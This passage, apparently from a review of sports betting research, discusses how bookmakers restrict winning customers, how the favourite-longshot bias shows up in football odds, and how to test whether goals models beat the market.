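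The $957.50 comes to $3.61 per bet. If finding, checking and placing each bet took ten minutes, the work paid about $22 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the software and collecting the data. The team placed only about a tenth of the bets that the simulation would have made, because nobody was available to bet around the clock. They also could not recover €90 from the bookmaker Doxxbet after it closed its website to customers.

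After a few months, the bookmakers began to restrict the team's accounts. They held some bets for "manual inspection", then usually refused them or offered a maximum below $50. William Hill accepted about $24 on one bet, Interwetten about $11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. At an expected return of 7%, a $1.25 bet would earn about nine cents on average. The team gave up, partly because the limits made the profit too small and partly because they suspected that the firms were not limiting bets at random.

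### How many customers bookmakers restrict

Official figures cover most of the British online market, whereas one team's experience may be unusual. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data that the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, collected from some of the largest firms. Of the 14,923,840 accounts that placed at least one bet in 2024, the firms had restricted 643,779 (4.3%) for commercial reasons. The figures cover all sports, and one person may hold several accounts.

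Firms most often restrict an account by reducing its maximum stake to a percentage of what other customers may bet. They had done this to 62% of restricted accounts, and nearly 60% of the reductions were to less than a tenth of the normal maximum. Firms had closed 52% of restricted accounts, often after reducing the stakes first, and had cut the maximum to zero on others without closing them.

| | All active accounts | Restricted accounts |
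|---|---|---|
| In profit over the account's lifetime | 25.4% | 46.8% |
| In loss | 72.5% | 51.3% |

(The rest had broken even or lacked data.)

Firms restrict winners more often than losers, but the figures imply that they had restricted only about 8% of the accounts in profit, compared with 3% of those in loss. More than half of the restricted customers were losing money. A quarter of all accounts were in profit, and most of those customers had probably placed a few lucky bets, so a bookmaker that banned every winner would drive away people who would lose later. Bookmakers probably look at how customers bet, for example whether they regularly take odds that are longer than other firms'. A bettor who follows the rule of Kaunitz and colleagues, or any model tested at the best odds, would do this and so attract attention even while losing.

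Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* contrasts the 4.3% restriction rate for accounts with the newspaper's own survey, in which 31.8% of respondents had met restrictions in the previous year. Racing Post readers who answer a betting survey are likely to bet more, and perhaps better, than most people, and they tend to have several accounts. Somebody with nine accounts, each with a 4.3% chance of restriction, would have about a one-in-three chance of being restricted at least once if the chances were independent. The two figures are therefore less contradictory than they look, but neither measures the chance that somebody with a profitable model would keep an account open.

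British law allows these restrictions. Rhodes points out that firms may choose their customers as long as they do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and that successful bettors are not a protected group. Some countries limit the practice. The Racing Post mentions Australian "minimum bet" rules, under which a bookmaker must accept bets up to a specified winning amount, and Vixio, a news service on gambling regulation, describes a right to bet in Spain.

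### Is a market that refuses winners efficient?

If bookmakers can refuse or limit bets from winning customers, an error in the odds can last. In most markets, people who notice that a price is too low keep buying until it rises. Suppose a firm offers 2.40 on a home win when the fair odds are 2.26. If anyone could bet as much as they liked, the firm would have to cut the odds or lose heavily. If it caps skilled customers at $5, each of their bets costs it about 30 cents on average, and it can keep offering 2.40 to attract other customers. Kaunitz and colleagues suggest that firms sometimes offer such odds to attract customers, or to reduce their exposure when too many people have backed the other side.

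The odds would then be wrong, but nobody could earn much from them. If each bet takes ten minutes and has an expected profit of 30 cents, the expected profit is $1.80 an hour. On this view, football betting is economically efficient for bettors, because no strategy leaves a profit after expenses and the value of the bettor's time. A published profit would reflect odds that the bookmaker never meant to offer to someone with a good model.

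Kaunitz and colleagues reject this conclusion. They argue that a market is inefficient if any strategy consistently makes money in it, and that bookmakers compensate by restricting successful customers. They call the market "rigged" and want governments either to make bookmakers admit that they ban winners or to stop them from doing it.

The two sides agree on the facts but define "efficient" differently. Under the definition in Fama's 1970 survey, a market is efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. An outlying price fails this test because it does not reflect the information in other firms' public odds, and refusing bets at that price does not make it more accurate. Under Jensen's definition, a market is efficient if nobody can make a profit after costs, and the same market meets this definition once the restrictions take effect. Kaunitz and colleagues made a profit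 before then, though a small one for five months of work, so the market was at most nearly efficient even by Jensen's definition.

The restrictions are also some evidence that some customers can beat the odds, because bookmakers would have little reason to turn anyone away if no customer could expect to win. However, bookmakers might be restricting people who exploit free-bet promotions, or mistaking lucky customers for skilled ones. The official figures do not separate these reasons.

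The objection is strongest against profits at the best odds, which require the bettor to keep choosing the firm with the most generous price. It is weaker against the 21% profit that Boshnakov and colleagues reported at average odds. On most matches several firms offer the average price or better, so the bettor could spread the bets among them and would not look like someone hunting for mistakes. The firms might still restrict a customer who kept winning, but the profit would probably last longer. Even if nobody could collect it, it would imply a widespread error in the odds.

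### Exchanges and bookmakers that accept winners

Betting exchanges have no such reason to refuse winners, because losing customers pay the winnings. Some bookmakers, most famously Pinnacle, also advertise that they accept winning customers. They work with low margins and change their odds when informed customers bet. At these firms, an error in the odds should attract bets until the odds are corrected, and a bettor who finds such an error can collect the profit.

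A model that made money at their odds would therefore be much better evidence against economic efficiency than one that made money at the best odds of 40 firms. On an exchange, its profits would also have to cover the commission. If the home team has a 47% chance of winning, a bettor breaks even at odds of 2.13 with no commission and at 2.19 with a commission of 5%. Another customer also has to take the other side of the bet, so only part of a large stake may be matched at the quoted odds.

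The strategy of Kaunitz and colleagues would be hard to use in such a market, because it needs one firm's odds to differ from the rest. A goals model could be used there, since it produces its own estimate of the probabilities. Researchers could test it on Pinnacle's recorded odds or on exchange prices after commission, and the argument about closed accounts would then not apply.

Even exchanges sometimes charge winners more. *Information in Speculative Markets Revised* examines an exchange that introduced a tax on a few traders, which seems to have driven some of them away. Relative to a control market, the exchange's prices forecast race results almost as well after the tax as before, so most of the information had apparently come from the many traders the tax did not affect. If the same is true of football, excluding a few experts would not be enough to explain large errors in exchange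 odds. Bookmakers could also copy those odds, which makes it harder for a large error to last across the whole market even if every bookmaker turns winners away.

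## What tests of the odds themselves find

The competing explanations of betting profits disagree mainly about the odds. A model can find predictable errors in the odds, but it earns a lasting profit only if those errors persist and exceed the bookmaker's margin. Researchers can check whether such errors exist, how large they are and whether they persist by comparing thousands of odds with match results. They don't need a football model, a betting threshold or a staking rule to do this.

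### Regressing results on the odds

The usual test treats the odds as a forecast and checks whether it is right on average at every level of probability. Each match supplies three observations: the home win, the draw and the away win. The researcher records 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other two, then fits a straight line:

result = α + β × implied probability

If the market is statistically efficient, outcomes happen as often as their odds imply, so those with an implied probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. The intercept α is then zero and the slope β is one. A slope above one means that favourites win more often than their odds imply and outsiders less often, so bets on outsiders lose more than bets on favourites. A slope below one means the reverse.

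The test needs two adjustments. Results vary most when the probability is near 50%, so the researcher gives those observations less weight. Exactly one of a match's three outcomes must happen, so its three observations depend on one another, and the standard errors have to allow for this.

The conclusion can depend on which version of the probability goes into the regression. Hegarty and Whelan used the average closing odds on 84,230 European matches and ran the regression with two versions. The first was the rescaled probabilities, which sum to one, and the second was the raw inverse odds, which Pope and Peel used in 1989 on the theory that the bookmaker's margin affects only the intercept.

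| | Rescaled probabilities | Raw inverse odds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope | 1.075 | 1.009 |
| Standard error | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Distance from a slope of one | 10.7 standard errors | 1.3 standard errors |
| Conclusion | Biased odds | No bias found |

The two tests use the same matches and odds, so one of them must be misleading. In a statistically efficient market, inverse odds equal the true probability divided by the expected payout. The expected payout here averaged about 0.935 per unit staked, so in an efficient market the inverse odds would be about 7% too high and their slope would be about 0.935. A slope of one is therefore evidence of bias. Multiplying the rescaled slope of 1.075 by 0.935 gives 1.005, so the margin almost completely offsets the bias in the inverse-odds test. Hegarty and Whelan also simulated markets with and without a favourite-longshot bias. The rescaled test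 tended to identify both correctly, while the inverse-odds test did not.

Pope and Peel's version would be right if the bookmaker added the same amount to each probability. Suppose it adds 2.3 percentage points to each of the three outcomes, which gives an overround of 6.9%. An outcome with a true probability of 14% then has an inverse odds of 16.3% and pays back 0.86 per unit staked on average, while an outcome at 63% pays back 0.96. The slope on the inverse odds is exactly one, but the bets have different expected returns, so the market is statistically inefficient. The roughly constant three-point gap in the data of Kaunitz and colleagues suggests that real odds look much like this.

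### The size of the bias

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, divided the 252,690 possible bets on the same matches into ten equal groups by implied probability. Bets in the lowest group, with an average implied probability of 14%, lost 17% of stakes, while those in the highest group, averaging 63%, lost 2%. The difference remained after they controlled for league and season, so it does not come from mixing competitions with different margins.

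The regression line gives a prediction for any bet. The next table applies it to a match with the average margin. The last column shows how small the overround would have to be for the bet to break even, if the bias stayed the same.

| Implied probability | Predicted frequency | Expected return | Break-even overround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | −22.8% | Below zero |
| 25% | 24.4% | −8.8% | Below zero |
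| 45% | 45.9% | −4.6% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 62.0% | −3.3% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 83.5% | −2.4% | 4.4% |

The errors in probability are never more than about four points, but an error of 1.7 points on an outsider at 10% reduces the expected payout by a sixth. The same error on a strong favourite would barely change the expected payout.

At average odds, even the 1% of bets with the shortest odds lost 0.3%. When Hegarty and Whelan used the regression to predict the payout on every bet, only 343 of the 252,690 had an expected profit, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero profit for only 14 of those. A bettor who knew about the bias could therefore have lost much less than other people, but would have found almost no bets worth making.

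### How long the bias has lasted

The favourite-longshot bias is much older than online betting. Constantinou and Fenton report that Cain, Law and Peel found it in British odds from 1991–92, but saw no sign of a profitable strategy of betting on favourites. Constantinou and Fenton simulated £1 bets at average odds on the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2005 to 2012. Losses rose as the bets moved towards outsiders, and bets on the strongest favourites nearly broke even. The pattern was consistent in every country except Germany.

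Tests of the odds suggest that the bias weakened in the last seasons, but the evidence is very noisy. Bets on outcomes with less than a 10% chance lost between 33% and 83% in each of the first five seasons, earned 20% in 2010–11 and lost 19% in 2011–12. The 2010–11 profit came from a run of surprising Premier League results. With 100 bets at odds of 13, luck alone would typically move the return by 35 percentage points. Favourites with more than an 80% chance earned about 8% in one season and 10% in another, but these figures have the same selection problem as any betting record that picks out its best seasons.

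The bias persisted in later data. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* measured it separately at five bookmakers, over seasons up to 2024. The method raises the inverse of each outcome's odds to a power, β, and rescales the results to sum to one. A β of one gives ordinary proportional rescaling, while a β above one moves probability from outsiders to favourites.

| Bookmaker | Fitted β | Home probability at odds of 2.10, 3.40 and 3.60 |
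|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.00 | 45.4% |
| Pinnacle | 1.06 | 46.2% |
| Bet365 | 1.08 | 46.4% |
| Bet&Win | 1.12 | 47.0% |
| William Hill | 1.12 | 47.0% |
| Interwetten | 1.15 | 47.3% |

All five firms' odds were biased in the same direction. The bias was smallest at Pinnacle, which accepts winning customers, and largest at Interwetten, which had the widest margins in Constantinou and Fenton's comparison. In the worked match, correcting for the bias raises the home team's probability by one or two percentage points, but even the largest correction leaves it below the 47.6% needed to break even.

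Draws are usually less likely than at least one of the other results, so a method that corrects for the favourite-longshot bias tends to lower their probability. The same study found that such corrections predicted too few draws, whereas plain rescaling predicted about the right number. Hegarty and Whelan found something similar in the returns. At the same implied probability, a bet on the draw returned about 2.5 points more than a bet on the home team. The difference was only weakly significant, and bets on the draw still lost money, but the agreement between the two methods makes the result more credible. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because they take their odds from the same archive.

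Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2019) examined 51 online bookmakers' odds on more than 16,000 English matches since 2010 and concluded that they were generally unbiased, both between favourites and outsiders and between home wins, draws and away wins. However, their regression used inverse odds without rescaling them to remove the bookmaker's margin, and in that regression a biased market with a normal margin would produce a slope near one. The sample was large enough to detect bias with rescaled odds. If English odds had the average European bias, the slope would have been more than four standard errors from one.

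In *Efficiency of online football betting markets* (2019), Angelini and De Angelis tested 11 European leagues separately, with odds from 41 bookmakers over 11 years. At the best odds, they judged eight leagues efficient and found inefficiencies large enough to imply profits in the other three. They also used the inverse odds, but this is less of a problem at the best odds, where the margin is close to zero. The small samples are a bigger problem. A 20-team league plays about 4,200 matches in 11 years, and even the better test would detect the average European bias in a sample of that size only about two times in three. The different results are therefore weak evidence that the leagues differ in efficiency.

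Germany was the exception in Constantinou and Fenton's results, and Gross and Rebeggiani studied it more closely. Using data from the top two divisions of Germany and England from 2006 to 2016, they tested whether the closing odds were unbiased, then looked for profitable bets with an ordered probit model and public information. They concluded that the market was "surprisingly close to the efficiency benchmark", given its taxes, the cost of switching bookmakers and the limits on competition. German bettors have paid tax on their stakes since 2012, so they would have gained even less from a small error in the odds than English bettors.

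### The same matches in the handicap market

If bookmakers were bad at estimating outsiders' chances, the error should also appear in other bets on the same matches. Hegarty and Whelan tested this with Asian handicap bets.

Refunds complicate the calculation because they leave three unknown probabilities and only two odds. With a one-goal handicap, for example, the favourite can win by two or more goals, win by exactly one (and everyone gets their stake back), or fail to win. Hegarty and Whelan therefore set the chance of a refund to its historical average for that type of handicap. This assumption is reasonable because the odds did not help to predict refunds in the 63,468 matches where one was possible.

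Suppose a handicap bet has a 25% chance of being refunded, and the odds are 2.00 on the favourite and 1.86 on the outsider. If both bets have the same expected payout, the favourite covers the handicap with probability 0.75 × 1.86 / 3.86, or 36.1%, and the outsider's bet wins with probability 38.9%. Each bet then returns an average of 0.973 per unit staked, including refunds.

The probabilities calculated this way matched the results. The regression slope did not differ significantly from one, and bets with a low chance of winning did not lose more than the rest. The table compares the two markets at similar probabilities.

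| Average implied probability | Loss on match-result bets | Loss on handicap bets |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| 48% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

There was weak evidence of the opposite bias in the handicap market, since the two groups of bets most likely to win did slightly worse than the least likely. The whole difference was about two points, compared with 15 in the match-result market.

The match-result bias therefore cannot be due to ignorance of the teams' chances, because a firm that offers both bets could use its accurate handicap odds to correct its match-result odds. Hegarty and Whelan attribute the difference in bias between the two kinds of bet to the customers. Bookmakers such as Pinnacle, which welcome well-informed customers, take most of their football bets on handicaps. The traditional bookmakers that restrict winning customers dominate betting on match results and spend more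 on advertising than on compiling odds. When they offer handicaps, they mostly copy the odds of firms such as Pinnacle and add a larger margin.

Handicap odds also adjusted well to a change that past scores could not have predicted. Home advantage fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when teams played without spectators, and Whelan reports in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* that the handicap odds predicted this fall perfectly. A goals model fitted to earlier seasons would have overestimated home advantage until enough new results had accumulated. However, Winkelmann, Deutscher and Ötting (2021) reported that bookmakers mispriced the loss of home advantage in the German Bundesliga, so efficiency in one market may not extend to every league or kind of bet.

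### Comparing one bookmaker with another

The regressions on average odds do not detect errors by single firms, because unusually high odds at one bookmaker barely change the average. Comparing odds across firms can reveal such errors, most clearly when the differences allow arbitrage.

The frequency of arbitrage has varied a great deal. Pope and Peel found many opportunities among four bookmakers in 1980–82, ignoring tax, but Dixon and Pope found none in the 1990s, and neither did Forrest, Goddard and Simmons in 1998–2003. Vlastakis, Dotsis and Markellos later found that opportunities among six bookmakers were rare but highly profitable. The counts by Constantinou and Fenton show a large increase:

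| | 2005–06 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 14 leagues | 5,338 | 5,265 |
| Matches with arbitrage | 264 (4.9%) | 832 (15.8%) |
| Average profit on those in the Premier League | 2.29% | 0.52% |

Lower margins explain much of the increase in arbitrage. When each firm's overround is 12%, two firms have to disagree widely before the probabilities implied by their best odds add up to less than 100%. At 6%, a modest disagreement is enough. Arbitrage can therefore become more common without the odds becoming less accurate. Firms' forecasts hardly differed in accuracy. Constantinou and Fenton scored them with the ranked probability score, which compares the forecast probabilities with the result and is lower for better forecasts. In the Premier League in 2011–12, seven bookmakers scored between 0.2010 and 0.2022.

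The same scores did not improve over the seven seasons. Constantinou and Fenton contrast this with the improvement that Forrest and colleagues found in an earlier period. The comparison is not exact, because a season with many surprises produces worse scores even if the odds are as good as before. The Premier League's average score varied from 0.178 to 0.201 between seasons, far more than it did between firms.

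Some recorded arbitrage is probably not real. In one English fourth-tier season, a single match offered a guaranteed return of 4.05%, an outlier that a typing error could have produced. In a similar test on tennis, Hegarty and Whelan removed 16 matches where the average odds across many bookmakers implied arbitrage, because they thought the odds had probably been recorded wrongly.

Elaad and colleagues found a less dramatic disagreement between bookmakers that is harder to dismiss as a recording error. Individual bookmakers' odds did not fully reflect the information in their competitors' odds, so a bettor could improve on one firm's forecast by looking at the others. Kaunitz and colleagues exploited this weakness by betting at outlying prices.

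Exchange odds can serve as the standard instead of other bookmakers' odds. In *Prediction accuracy of different market structures* (2010), Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch compared bookmakers with a major exchange on all 5,478 matches in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain over three seasons. The exchange's odds predicted the results more accurately. The researchers then simulated bets wherever a bookmaker offered higher odds than the exchange implied. These bets returned more than average, and in some cases made a profit. This is close to a direct test of economic efficiency because anybody could see both prices, although the returns depend on the bookmaker accepting the bet.

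Exchange prices are also biased. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Whelan (2026) distinguishes customers who post offers from those who accept them. On Betfair, customers who accepted offers before kick-off lost more on bets with a lower chance of winning, much as bookmakers' customers do. Those who posted offers roughly broke even, in data from more than 200,000 matches. Late in matches, though, even those who posted offers lost increasing amounts on outsiders.

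Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, also found mispricing on an exchange, before and during matches, but in the opposite direction. They treated the first goal as news that arrives at an exactly known time, and found that the odds implied too low a chance of winning for outsiders who had just scored. Because the two studies' findings differ on which bets are overpriced, a researcher who uses exchange prices as the standard has to state which side of the trade each price comes from and when the trade took place.

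### Odds that are wrong on purpose

Bookmakers can estimate match results well enough to price handicaps accurately, so a lasting bias in match-result odds needs a commercial explanation. Hegarty and Whelan argue that firms maximise profit instead of minimising risk, and that they charge more to customers who are less sensitive to price. They therefore reject the popular belief that a firm sets its odds to attract balanced stakes and earn the same profit whatever the result.

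Their example is a match between Manchester City and Burnley in which City have an 80% chance of winning and Burnley a 20% chance (ignoring the draw). Some people are ten points too optimistic about each team. City's optimists believe in a 90% chance and will accept odds as low as 1.11 instead of the fair 1.25, which costs them 11% of their stake on average. Burnley's optimists believe in a 30% chance and will accept 3.33 instead of 5.00, which costs them 33%. The same error in probability makes the outsider's backers willing to take a much worse price, so the bookmaker can offer them one. This can happen even if no bettor enjoys risk and bettors' beliefs are right on average.

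An older explanation is that bettors like risk and will pay for the chance of a large win. Moskowitz and Vasudevan gave this explanation for American sports, where they found a favourite-longshot bias in bets on the winner but not in point-spread bets. Each side of a point-spread bet has about an even chance, so neither is riskier. Hegarty and Whelan point out that football handicap bets differ in risk, with chances of a full payout ranging from about 26% to 53%, yet the riskier bets do not lose more on average. If a taste for risk were the whole explanation, some bias should appear in handicap bets too.

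The best-known evidence of deliberate pricing comes from Levitt's *Why are Gambling Markets Organised so Differently from Financial Markets?* (2004), which used data on both the prices and the bets placed on American football. Bookmakers were better forecasters than their customers, who backed favourites too often. The bookmakers exploited this mistake by making favourites slightly too expensive, rather than trying to balance the stakes. In football match-result betting, however, outsiders are the expensive bets, so Levitt's data support deliberate pricing but not a general rule about which team the bookmaker will overprice.

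Popularity does not have a consistent effect either. Constantinou and Fenton report that Forrest and Simmons found more generous odds for popular teams, which makes sense if their many supporters compare prices and firms compete for them. By contrast, Constantinou and colleagues thought odds on Liverpool were too short because of the club's name. To tell which customers accepted poor prices, researchers would need records of stakes, which bookmakers rarely publish.

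Outsiders may also have poor odds because bookmakers need a much larger margin on them to protect themselves against informed bettors. Suppose ordinary customers stake 950 on a favourite with a 95% chance and 50 on an outsider with a 5% chance, and somebody who already knows the result stakes 10 on the winner. If the outsider's odds are 18, that person wins 170 when the outsider wins, which costs the bookmaker 8.50 per match on average. The bookmaker would need to keep 17% of the 50 that ordinary customers stake on the outsider to recover this. If the favourite's odds are 1.04, the informed bets on it cost only 0.38 per match on average, or 0.04% of the 950 that ordinary customers stake on it.

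Shin's method of removing the margin assumes that bookmakers charge it because some bettors have inside information, but football provides little support for this idea. If insiders caused the margins, firms with lower margins should have fewer informed customers and less accurate odds. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* found no significant relationship between margins and accuracy across bookmakers and seasons. Whelan argues that existing estimates of the share of insiders only measure the margin, and that in a realistic model even a very small share would make the market collapse.

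Whelan showed in 2024 that, even without insiders, competing bookmakers who dislike risk will offer worse odds on outsiders if their customers disagree about the chances. A large payout on an outsider is a bigger shock to a small firm than a series of small payouts on favourites. In this model the bias does not depend on a firm having the power to overcharge, so competition between dozens of bookmakers need not remove it.

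The 2026 odds-only study assumes instead that the bookmaker wants the same profit from every result. The rule derived from this assumption subtracts slightly more from the inverse odds on outsiders than on favourites. In the worked match, it gives probabilities of 46.2%, 27.7% and 26.1%. The rule forecast better than the existing odds-only methods at three of the five bookmakers. That makes it useful for estimating probabilities, but it is not evidence about the bookmaker's motive, because several motives would produce higher margins on outsiders.

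### Whether a goals model is betting on the same biases

A goals model can make money from a known bias without adding information about the teams. For example, it might give favourites higher probabilities than rescaled odds do. It would then bet mostly on favourites, where average losses are smallest, and do better than random bets. The researcher would credit the model, although a rule that ignored the teams' names and past scores would have done as well.

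The simplest check is to compare the model's return with the return on bets at similar odds. Suppose a model loses 1% on 600 bets, placed at average odds on favourites with an implied probability of 60%. Equal stakes on every available bet would lose 7.8%, so the model seems to beat chance by 6.8 points, more than two standard errors. But other bets on 60% favourites lose only about 3.3%, which cuts the model's advantage to 2.3 points, less than one standard error. The random strategies of Wunderlich and Memmert could provide this comparison if each random bet had roughly the same odds as the model's bet. If the model mostly backs home teams, the random bets should too.

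The favourite-longshot bias makes some published profits look more impressive. Rules based on the value ratio tend to pick outsiders, the group with the worst expected returns. Rue and Salvesen's winning bets in the Premier League had average odds of about 4.5. Betting blindly at such odds, with the margins of the 1990s, would probably have lost around 15%, so the bias cannot explain their profit of about 40%. It also cannot explain the 21% that Boshnakov and colleagues reported at average odds, since even bets on 80% favourites lose about 2% at those odds.

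Small profits at the best odds are more doubtful. If the best odds have no overround and the bias is the same as at average odds, blind bets on 60% favourites would earn 3.3%. The pi-ratings returned 3.1% at the best odds. If those bets were mostly on favourites, the bias alone could account for the profit. A record of the odds on each bet would show whether they were.

A better test corrects the odds for the bias first, for example with a β fitted to earlier seasons, and then regresses results on the model's probability and the corrected odds together. In the worked match, proportional rescaling gives the home team 45.4% and a β of 1.12 gives 47.0%. The goals model gives 49.0%, so the correction reduces the gap from 3.6 points to 2.0. If the model's weight in the regression drops to zero after the correction, its earlier weight came only from the bias. If the weight stays positive on new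 matches, the model contains information that the odds lack.

Handicap odds show little bias to exploit, so they provide a further check on whether a model has real information about the teams. Such information should also help to predict handicap results. In Constantinou's 13-season test, the most profitable threshold for each market returned 16.9% on match results at the best odds and 2.9% on handicaps. The gap is consistent with the model profiting partly from biased match-result odds, but luck in the choice of thresholds could also have produced much of it. A regression on all the matches would separate these explanations better than the returns do.
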